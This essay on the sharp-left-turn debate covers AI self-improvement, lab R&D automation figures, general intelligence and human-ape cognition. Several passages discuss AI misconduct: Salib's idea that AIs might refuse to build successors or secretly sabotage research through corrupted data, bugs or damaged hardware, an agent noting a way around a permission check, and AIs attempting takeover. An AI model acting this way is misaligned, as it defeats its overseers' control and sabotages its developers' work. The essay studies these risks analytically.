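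He expects an AI to become able to recognize this danger first, then to improve itself, and last to align its successors, because ordinary people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would therefore stop and work on alignment first, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have any say." If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AIs would have no reason to pause, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

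AIs in a laboratory may not have much say in whether their successors are trained, because the company makes that decision and divides the work among many agents. An agent that speeds up a piece of code may not know that the code will help train its replacement. Salib recognizes part of this difficulty. In a footnote, he excludes AI tools that are unaware of their own goals, and calls people's use of such tools to improve AI "a serious danger". He also accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, for instance by letting millions of human-level AIs work together.

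A model that understood its position might still refuse to help build its successor. But its developers could retrain it or use another model, and they would probably replace it eventually whatever it did, so refusing wouldn't save its goals. It might do better by helping and trying to influence the successor's goals. Salib also suggests that AIs could work together to corrupt data, add bugs or damage hardware to stop people from improving AI. That could slow progress, but developers whose models were secretly sabotaging their work would already have a serious alignment problem.

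His argument works best for a single AI that has stable goals and can decide for itself whether to change. It gives much less reason to expect the laboratory loop to stop.

### How much AI research AI now does

The laboratory loop is the one people can observe today, mostly through figures AI companies publish about themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction with a person supervising.

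According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, but Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

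The index also measures how Anthropic divides its work rather than how fast the work goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 per cent of the time, so research would go only about 35 per cent faster. In practice AI presumably speeds up the collaborative work too, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding is also self-reported.

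In the 15 September version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the loop would have to be for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of researchers and chips stays fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. If the units in the earlier table were points on this index and every round took the same time, self-sustaining acceleration would mean a k above 1.

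Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the loop accelerates if the result is greater than 1:

- **The return to research** compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this at 1.
- **The effect of capability on research** is how much one more index point increases research effort. They had almost no direct evidence for it.
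- **The effect of better algorithms on capability** comes out at about 6.5, from data on how scores rise with computing power.

The unknown quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

In a survey used for comparison, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

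That suggests the loop wasn't yet strong enough, but the calculation is uncertain. The 9 per cent rests on the engineers' own estimates, which the authors think are very likely too high. But it is also an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been increasing, so the latest points may have a larger effect than the average. In a July METR note about an earlier version, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

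An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and they measure what it spends on the agents rather than what it gains from them.

METR has tried to measure the results from outside the companies, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work and roughly $2,500, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions. The contest is a narrow test, and that version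 had few easy gains left.

More independent evidence is hard to get. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In October 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* still treated highly autonomous self-improvement as uncertain because AI systems struggled with long and complex tasks.

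Few of these measurements bear on whether alignment is keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates. Anthropic has reported that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent among projects that AI itself was driving. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and warns that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. The shares also don't measure whether the safety research is succeeding.

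## General intelligence without self-improvement

An AI could take the sharp left turn without doing any AI research. In the footnote that distinguishes the sharp left turn from recursive self-improvement, Soares says that he means something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". As evidence, he says that humans don't understand or control their own minds well enough to improve them recursively, but still outstrip the other animals "pretty handily".

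If he is right about humans, a species can get far ahead without self-improvement, but one case isn't enough to estimate how likely an AI is to do the same.

Some of the confusion comes from MIRI's earlier arguments. Three days before Soares named the sharp left turn, he and Bensinger published *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* in reply to a critic who thought Yudkowsky's long attention to the subject might be a sign of poor reasoning. MIRI had often used the idea against people such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected trends in computing to continue unchanged even once AI could do AI research. A feedback loop was an easy way to explain why those trends might not continue. Someone can make that argument without believing that the loop has to start before AI becomes dangerous.

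### Is there a core of general intelligence?

Soares believes good thinking has a simple underlying logical structure, as arithmetic does. The same laws of arithmetic determine the result whether people pool and divide apples, coins or sheep. He therefore expects many kinds of training to teach the same ways of thinking.

Soares calls this structure an attractor well. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls towards the bottom, and he thinks training pushes systems towards general intelligence in a similar way. That would also explain how natural selection reached it without foresight. He also thinks a system can become much more capable without getting close to ideal reasoning, since humans do an enormous number of things better than chimps even though human thinking is far from ideal.

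People in the debate call this supposed structure the core of general intelligence. The DeepMind team describes it as a most effective way of updating beliefs and choosing actions.

*General intelligence*, a reference article, supposes that some set of factors, present in human brains and missing from chimpanzee brains, adds up to one central ability to learn fields for which people have no instinct. This core would explain, for example, how a human can look at a beehive and a beaver dam, which the animals build by instinct, and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside it.

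But the claim that general intelligence came from a set of factors is weaker than the claim that it has a core. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what made the difference for our ancestors. It might have been communication, abstract concepts, something nobody has thought of, or a mixture in which every part had to be good enough before the whole worked. If it was a mixture, human generality would be real, but there might be no simple structure for training to find.

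Some critics doubt that general intelligence exists. According to The New Atlantis, the writer Kevin Kelly denies that humans have general-purpose minds or that AIs will. The magazine's reviewer agrees with him that people wrongly treat intelligence as one unified thing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls general intelligence illusory. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) replies that LeCun's claim holds only if "general" means able to solve every possible problem in every possible universe. It calls that ability "universality" and uses "generality" to mean the capacity to become competent in new fields by learning. *General intelligence* makes a similar point. Humans can work out how to launch space probes but can't reverse a strong cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to unscramble, and that failure doesn't make them only as general as chimps.

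The reply seems right about what humans can do. Kelly's doubts are a stronger objection to Soares's attractor well, because people's ability to learn many fields doesn't show that they use one compact method for all of them, or that training an AI will lead to such a method.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They instead compare two ways of learning to get around a new town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares think some kinds of learning are more like Beth's.

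They also say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. A variant of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, broke previous records in chess, and they say the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a stricter view, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and changes drastically when it gains it. That view fits the strong version of the sharp left turn. If generality comes in degrees, an AI could still become dangerous, but developers could study partly general systems first.

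The dispute matters for testing. If every science relies on the same core ability, an AI that can do original astrophysics already has most of what it needs for biochemistry, and it could become dangerous in a field where nobody has tested it. If there is no such core, an AI is more likely to gain abilities one field at a time, and tests in each field would give better warning.

### How abilities could spread

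The DeepMind team collected ways an AI might gain abilities outside its training. In most of them, nobody redesigns the AI, and its parameters don't have to change.

**Learning faster than the training process.** Developers decide when to run gradient descent, but a network might acquire a general method of learning that replaces its separate rules of thumb for each field. It could then learn from what it reads or tries while working. Humans did something similar when they began to learn from each other, which is much faster than genetic change. An AI might also look for instructions that improve its performance, or give parts of a job to copies of itself and keep the methods that work.

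An AI that forgets everything between tasks starts each one with the same knowledge. With a permanent memory, it could build on earlier work until it knew so much that the methods that had kept it safe no longer worked. Developers might try to restrict its memory and fail, because an AI that answers questions on a public website can later read that website and recover some of what it knew.

**Longer reasoning.** Some problems take a long chain of steps, each depending on the last. An AI that loses track after 20 steps can't solve a problem that takes 200, even if it does each step well. More room to reason, or a more efficient way of reasoning, could let it solve such problems without learning any new facts.

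Improving one weak skill can greatly increase the share of projects an AI completes. Suppose a project succeeds only if four skills all work, and an AI is 95 per cent reliable at three of them and 10 per cent reliable at the fourth. If the failures are independent, it will complete about 9 per cent of its projects. If the fourth skill improves to 95 per cent, it will complete about 81 per cent, with no change in the other three. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing pieces, but they say there could be a dozen candidates for all anyone knows.

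The DeepMind team compares situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of its own situation, to the worked examples a language model might be given before a question. The examples can bring out an ability the model already had, without changing its parameters. Situational awareness might bring out an AI's existing abilities in the same way.

Safety training that works by adjusting parameters could fall behind in all these cases, because the AI changes between adjustments. That helps explain how developers could miss a problem, but not why an AI that has learned more would pursue something its developers don't want.

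### Byrnes's three ingredients

How can a mind go on improving if nobody redesigns it or gives it new data? In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. He thinks that this sort of progress has three ingredients:

- **generation**, which means producing new ideas;
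- **selection**, which means keeping the ones that work or make sense;
- **open-ended accumulation**, which means building further ideas on the ones that survived.

Evolution has all three, with genetic variants in place of ideas. So does science.

Selection is easy to give an AI in a few fields and hard in most others. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, came with a chess simulator that detects checkmate and could therefore determine who had won. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean can check formal proofs. Developers have also trained models to reason using problems with known answers, and found that the models improved on new scientific and mathematical problems, though Byrnes had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry.

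No program can determine with certainty whether a legal argument or a business plan is good. People judge these partly by experiment and partly by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Mathematicians built modern mathematics from scratch without proof assistants, and their discernment improved as they worked.

Pope agrees that an AI can teach itself if it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it, since it can make many attempts and train on the best. But he suggests that a fast takeoff might come from AIs gathering new data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists do. Byrnes thinks this leaves out the most important part, the discernment a scientist needs to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret their results. He thinks research needs evidence, but that discernment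 drives and directs it. Often, he says, the data already exist in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

Byrnes also imagines a cynic who says that fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no appreciable progress in 50 years. Byrnes grants that this has "a kernel of truth" but thinks it goes much too far. If the cynic were mostly right, the pace of experiments would hold an AI back in many fields, though not in programming, where it can test its work in seconds.

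In January 2025, Byrnes thought no publicly available model had all three ingredients to any significant degree, though he joked that this verdict might already be out of date. Models could judge whether an idea was plausible, but they couldn't make lasting corrections based on that judgement. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and new textbooks leave out discredited theories. A model could build on a correction only within one session, unless its developers included the correction in later training.

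AI systems have gone further since then. They clearly generate ideas, but people probably still do much of the selecting, since people at Anthropic review Claude's code and supervise the research it leads. Even with a clear measure of success, AI models added little in METR's training contest.

AI agents can also now accumulate knowledge by saving notes, code and results for later sessions, so a useful correction can outlast a conversation. But saving a note doesn't change the model's parameters, and the model may overlook the note or fail to follow it. People at AI labs also still decide what goes into the next round of training.

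New theorems from an AI wouldn't settle whether it has all three ingredients, because a proof assistant might have done the selecting. Better evidence would be an AI that made progress for months in a field such as economics and discarded its own mistakes without help.

In an exchange under his review, Byrnes says he isn't talking about AI doing AI research. He compares AIs building better AIs with the methods researchers use today to early humans using selective breeding or biotechnology to have more intelligent descendants. Early humans didn't do this, yet their descendants went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains.

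He therefore uses "sharp left turn" to mean the change from AI that can't learn in this open-ended way to AI that can. That definition leaves out alignment, so an AI could have all three ingredients and still do what its developers intend.

### Four combinations and some hard cases

Self-improvement and alignment failure can occur together or separately. The table below covers an AI whose abilities have already spread to many fields beyond its training.

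| | Alignment holds | Alignment fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The AI improves itself or its successors** | Each version is more capable than the last and still accepts correction. This is close to what Pope expects if a fast takeoff happens. | A sharp left turn by way of self-improvement |
| **The AI doesn't improve itself or its successors** | The AI learns new fields and still accepts shutdown. | A sharp left turn of the kind Soares mainly has in mind |

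Humans belong in the lower row if self-improvement means redesigning the mind. Their column depends on whether modern people still pursue what evolution selected them for, and the people Byrnes cites disagree about that.

**AlphaZero** doesn't belong anywhere in the table, although it improved enormously by training on games against itself. As it became a stronger player, it produced better games to train on, but it got no better at rewriting its learning algorithm, which people wrote. Its abilities are also narrow. The same algorithm can learn several board games, but a network that has learned only Go can't play chess.

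An agent that keeps notes becomes more capable while its parameters stay the same. If the notes are about a customer's database, the agent is learning its job much as a new employee would. If it also writes down better ways to plan and check its own work, its learning becomes hard to distinguish from self-improvement.

Its alignment could change in the same way. If the agent finds a permission check slow and records a way around it in its notes, every later session may begin with that advice, even though nobody has altered the model. However, its supervisors can read the notes, which is much easier than working out what its parameters encode.

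A laboratory whose models train their successors belongs in the upper row if the successors are better at AI research. The successors may also learn a great deal after training, so both processes can happen in one company. Its alignment methods would have to carry the right goals over from one model to the next, and those goals would have to survive whatever each model learned after training.

### Do writing, schooling and science count as self-improvement?

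Soares's human example depends on a narrow definition of recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, another reference article, defends such a definition. It says that people improve themselves by passing on knowledge, but that this is not recursive. It argues that if people never learned to modify their brains, new discoveries would eventually require more knowledge than anyone could gain in a lifetime. The article reserves "true" recursive self-improvement for drastic changes to the brain that would make people more intelligent, and so quicker to discover further changes.

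That definition seems too strict. Writing lets scholars build on the work of people they never met, and schools teach some of the people who later write better textbooks. Science produced the computers and statistical methods that make later science faster. These processes are recursive because the result of one round of improvement helps with the next. The limit of a human lifetime might eventually slow or stop this loop, but that wouldn't make it any less recursive. People also partly get around the limit by specializing.

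If culture counts as recursive self-improvement, humans show only that a species can outstrip the others without redesigning its brain. Soares can accept this and keep his main point, because an AI still wouldn't have to rewrite itself to become dangerous.

His distinction has to change, however, to one between improving the mind that learns and improving the knowledge and tools that mind can use. An AI might improve its knowledge and tools much faster than people have, since one copy could pass its notes to thousands of others in seconds, while each human child has to start school from the beginning.

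### Does the 2025 book need an intelligence explosion?

Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked whether its argument still depends on a very fast takeoff. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), says that it does and that the book barely defends the possibility of one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. Collier thinks this is true only if the superintelligence is so different from today's AI that studying today's AI can't teach people how to align it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one chance. She reports that Yudkowsky thinks his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

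The philosopher Will MacAskill was also disappointed by the book. In his review, he objects to "an implicit assumption of a future discontinuity in AI progress", according to a passage quoted on the website of CPA (M-L), an Australian communist party. He says in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he has written about the need to slow the intelligence explosion, so he isn't dismissing self-improvement.

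In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call recursive self-improvement at unprecedented speed "decently likely". But they say their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon and doesn't affect the eventual outcome.

Max Harms points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's fictional scenario is deliberately about AIs that can't improve themselves much until people have already lost control. The main AI, Sable, considers self-improvement but holds back because it can't be sure of keeping its goals, which is what Salib would expect.

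Harms also defends the claim that people get one chance. He compares a superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Engineers may know a lot about spacecraft, but they have only one real attempt to deflect the asteroid, because a failure would kill everyone. He says people would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they still wouldn't have experience of an AI that could succeed.

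Collier conceded in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had chosen the most extreme way of putting her point, and that it wasn't accurate. She still thinks the book's scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

Harms seems right that the argument doesn't depend on an AI improving itself. But Sable gets a sudden advantage from a new technique that makes it much more intelligent when it runs on more chips at once. The scenario therefore includes a jump in intelligence, which is closer to Collier's revised complaint.

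The asteroid comparison shows that people may get only one chance even if progress is slow. How well they can prepare depends on whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to the one that could take over. Harms accepts that a long period with weaker systems would help but doesn't think it would make the problem easy.

### What the difference changes in practice

People worried mainly about self-improvement should track how much AI research AI does and whether each model speeds up work on the next, while those worried about general intelligence should track how much a single model can learn after its training ends. A tester could keep a model's parameters fixed and have it work for a month in an unfamiliar field, using its own notes. If it did much better by the end, the tester should repeat all the safety tests, because the model might no longer accept correction as it did before. Anthropic's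 automation index might not change at all during that month.

Limiting AI research by AIs would therefore address only part of the danger. Anthropic has tried a limit of this general kind by giving its Fable 5 model safeguards that make it less effective on some requests without telling the user. It cited recursive self-improvement as a justification and estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison, who disliked the secrecy, wrote that the justification felt "pretty science-fiction".

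Effective limits on self-improvement might slow the laboratory loop, but they wouldn't stop human researchers from giving a model a better memory, or stop the model from learning bioengineering. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists an intelligence explosion, designing technology and strategic scheming as ways an AI might gain great power. Salib argues that if self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, regulators should redouble their attention to other risks from AI.

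Each process could also trigger the other. An AI that could learn almost any field could probably learn AI research, and its developers would have an obvious reason to use it for that. General intelligence would therefore probably soon start the laboratory loop, unless someone prevented it.

The self-improvement loop is less certain to produce general intelligence, since it can run on narrow skills such as programming. If it produced general intelligence by accident, the laboratory would have a model with abilities it hadn't been looking for, and would have tested its safety methods only on models without those abilities.

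## What separates humans from other apes

Soares uses humans as his example of general intelligence without self-improvement. According to *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, we shared an ancestor with these two species, our closest living relatives, around 6 million years ago. Since then, humans have reached the Moon, while wild chimpanzees still get much of their food with simple tools such as sticks and stones.

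Researchers have offered roughly three kinds of explanation. Individual humans may be more intelligent than individual chimps. Humans may be better at learning from each other, so that each generation adds to what the last one knew (cumulative culture). Or our ancestors may have made some gain that a species can make only once, such as language. All three could be partly true, but how much each contributed affects what we can learn about AI from human history.

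### Brain size and neurons

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 400 g. Size alone can't explain human abilities, because an elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours and some whales' brains are larger still. For a long time, scientists therefore compared brain size relative to body size. By one estimate, the human brain is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight.

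The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel doesn't think this ratio explains much. Capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. She argues that the number of neurons matters more, and in 2005 she and a colleague published a new way to count them. As she explains in an interview for MIRI, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), researchers break down preserved brain tissue into a liquid and count the cell nuclei in samples of it.

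Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that across rodent species, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Across primates the power is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52 g brain has 3.7 billion neurons, more than twice as many as the 1.6 billion in the 75 g brain of a capybara, a giant rodent.

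A 1.5 kg brain would have about 12 billion neurons under the rodent rule and about 93 billion under the primate rule. Her group found an average of 86 billion in human brains, which is close to the primate figure. This is what she means by calling the human brain a scaled-up primate brain.

| | Human | Chimpanzee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain mass | about 1.5 kg | about 400 g |
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 86 billion | about 28 billion (predicted) |
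| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | about 16 billion | 6 to 7 billion |

These figures are uncertain. The chimpanzee total comes from the primate rule rather than from a count of whole chimpanzee brains, so it can't also be evidence that chimps follow the rule. Herculano-Houzel has some evidence that great apes follow it, from cell counts in the cerebellums of orangutans and one gorilla. The human total is also disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion, and puts the range of estimates at 61 to 99 billion.

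The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fits the rule less well than the whole brain does. A primate brain of our size should have about 25 billion neurons in its cortex, and her group found 16 billion. But estimates for the human cortex vary a great deal. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion.

It also matters where the neurons are. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex had only about 5.6 billion (*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*), fewer than a chimp's.

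Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimps, but we are more than three times as good at thinking. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that new abilities may appear beyond certain thresholds. This is a reasonable guess, but she hasn't measured it.

Neurons also need a lot of energy. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates that every billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day. A human brain therefore needs about 516 kilocalories a day, around a quarter of what the whole body uses, while a chimp's would need about 170. She thinks great apes may not be able to find enough raw food to support a brain like ours. Our ancestors may have escaped that limit by learning to cook, which lets people get more energy from their food in much less time.

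### Organization and development

Two brains with the same number of neurons could still be wired differently. People have long looked for such a difference in the prefrontal cortex, which is behind the forehead and important for planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which this area made up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex) but 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. It also cites a study in which researchers computationally stretched a chimp brain to match a human one. To get a match, they had to expand the prefrontal cortex and part of the temporal lobe more than other areas.

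But Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that humans don't have an unusually large share of their cortical neurons in the prefrontal area. Both findings could be right, because an area can grow by gaining connections as well as neurons. Herculano-Houzel's claim about a scaled-up brain concerns the number of cells, and she accepts that prefrontal wiring and the relative sizes of different areas may help explain human thought.

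Human brains also develop differently. Herculano-Houzel cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's observation that the human brain keeps growing as if it belonged to a larger body. The brains of *Homo erectus*, an ancestor or close relative of ours, seem to have developed on a schedule more like a chimpanzee's. Longer brain growth could give a child more time to learn from other people while its brain is still developing. If so, a change in the brain could have helped our ancestors mainly by making culture more useful to them.

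### Children and apes on the same tests

We learn little about what the animals can do by comparing their brains. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre in Africa and Indonesia and were used to people. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from starting school.

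The team compared two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should do better than apes on every kind of task. If humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, young children should do better on social tasks but about the same on physical ones. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tasks tested learning from others, communication, and understanding what others see or want.

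| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward when its container changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution someone demonstrates | 86 | 10 | 7 |
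| Gesturing to show where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone tried and failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and chimps did equally well overall on the physical tasks, though each group was better at some of them. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans start with special skills for learning from other people, which help them develop almost everything else. They called this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

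The social gap depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstrated solution, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the gap would shrink from 38 points to about 20, still a clear difference, with the children averaging about 68 per cent and the chimps about 48. Guessing may also have hidden some differences on the physical tasks, because participants could succeed by chance on 90 per cent of them but only a third of the social tasks.

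The children also did better than the apes on physical tasks that involved judging causes before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. The team therefore suggested, as an alternative, that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts. That would be a more general ability than skill at social learning.

The chimps were ten years old on average and the children were two and a half, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about adults. The result shows that children of that age aren't far ahead of chimps at physical reasoning. It can't show whether the much larger difference between adults comes from what children learn afterwards or from how their brains mature.

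Later work gives more reason to be careful with these tests. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains are far smaller. Either a larger brain adds less than people assume, or the tests miss much of what it adds. If they miss the differences between chimps and macaques, they could also miss some of the differences between children and chimps.

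The social scores may also understate chimps' abilities. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimps watched someone who had a false belief about where an object was. The chimps looked towards where that person would search, although they knew the object was gone. They seem to have at least some grasp of what others believe, an ability researchers once thought only humans had.

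### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

One experiment seemed to show a young chimp beating humans at a non-social task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring. In the task that became famous, five numerals appeared on a touchscreen and were then covered by white squares. The chimp had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to scan the screen.

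When numerals were displayed only briefly, a young chimp called Ayumu got their order right nearly 80 per cent of the time, while university students managed about 40 per cent, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. With a longer display, he and the students did about equally well. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimps have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

But Ayumu had practised in many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. Two people trained on the task by other researchers matched his accuracy. In another experiment, two students did substantially better than Ayumu after enough practice. A third team found that people could do better than the first study suggested but that chimps could do better still, so not everyone agrees on who would win a fair contest.

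The result also depends heavily on one animal. Discover reports that Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than both her son and the students, although she was the first chimpanzee to learn to use Arabic numerals. The experiment therefore gives little support for a general chimp advantage. It does count against the idea that humans outperform chimps by a similar margin on every mental task, because a chimp can at least come close to us on this one.

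### Learning what nobody could invent alone

The children in Herrmann's study were furthest ahead of the apes when they had to copy someone else's solution. Cumulative culture also requires people to keep improving what they copy.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. Children in several groups reached the third stage, but only one chimpanzee and no capuchin did. The children taught each other by talking, copied each other's actions and shared their rewards. Those who received more of this help tended to get further. The researchers saw none of this package of behaviour in the other species.

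The experiment shows that children build on each other's solutions far more readily. But it doesn't show which behaviour matters most, because the children were doing several at once. Talking is both a way of teaching and a sign of language, so the result fits two of the three explanations about equally well.

Other researchers suspected that chimps couldn't learn from others any skill they couldn't have invented alone. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. For three months, they left two groups of chimps, 66 in all, with a puzzle box and everything needed to open it. None worked out how to use it. The team then taught one chimp in each group, and 14 others learned the skill, apparently by watching.

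That weakens the claim that only humans can learn skills they fail to invent, though three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimp could have solved the box. Humans also designed the skill and taught it to the first chimp, and the experiment doesn't show chimps improving it and passing on the better version. Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) found possible signs of that in the wild, where links between chimpanzee populations seem to have helped complex sets of tools develop and spread, but they describe only a few cases.

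Morgan and Feldman (2024) go further in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, arguing that other animals also have traditions that build up and are passed on accurately, so these features can't explain human success. In their view, the difference is that human culture has no obvious limit on what it can produce. Chimps may improve a way of getting at termites, but a human method of making rope can become part of a bow, a bridge or a ship, and each of those can lead to further inventions.

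This resembles the open-ended accumulation that Byrnes includes among his three ingredients. It seems a better description of how humans differ from chimps than the simple claim that we have cumulative culture and they don't, but it doesn't explain what makes human culture open-ended. Morgan and Feldman look for the cause in how people think, so a difference in individual minds could still cause the difference in cultures.

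### Large brains came long before farming

The fossil record shows that our ancestors' brains grew long before technology began to change quickly. Herculano-Houzel's chapter uses skull size to estimate how many neurons extinct species had. The dates below are conventional and rounded, and new finds could change the older ones.

| Roughly when | What appeared | Estimated neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
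| 4 million years ago | *Australopithecus* | 27 to 35 billion |
| 3.3 to 2.6 million years ago | The oldest known stone tools | |
| 1.9 million years ago | *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| 600,000 years ago | *Homo heidelbergensis*, and later the Neanderthals | 76 to 90 billion |
| 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* | about 86 billion |
| 12,000 years ago | Farming | |
| 400 years ago | Modern science | |

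If the history of *Homo sapiens* took one day, farming would begin at about 11:02 p.m. and modern science after 11:58. Brains of roughly our size are older than the species. For most of our history people made stone tools, and improvements that would now take a few years could take thousands.

A larger brain was therefore not enough to start rapid technological growth, though it may have been necessary. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours or larger, and they never took up farming. Social learning fits the timeline better, because accumulated knowledge can grow slowly for a long time and then faster as populations grow and people meet more strangers and keep written records.

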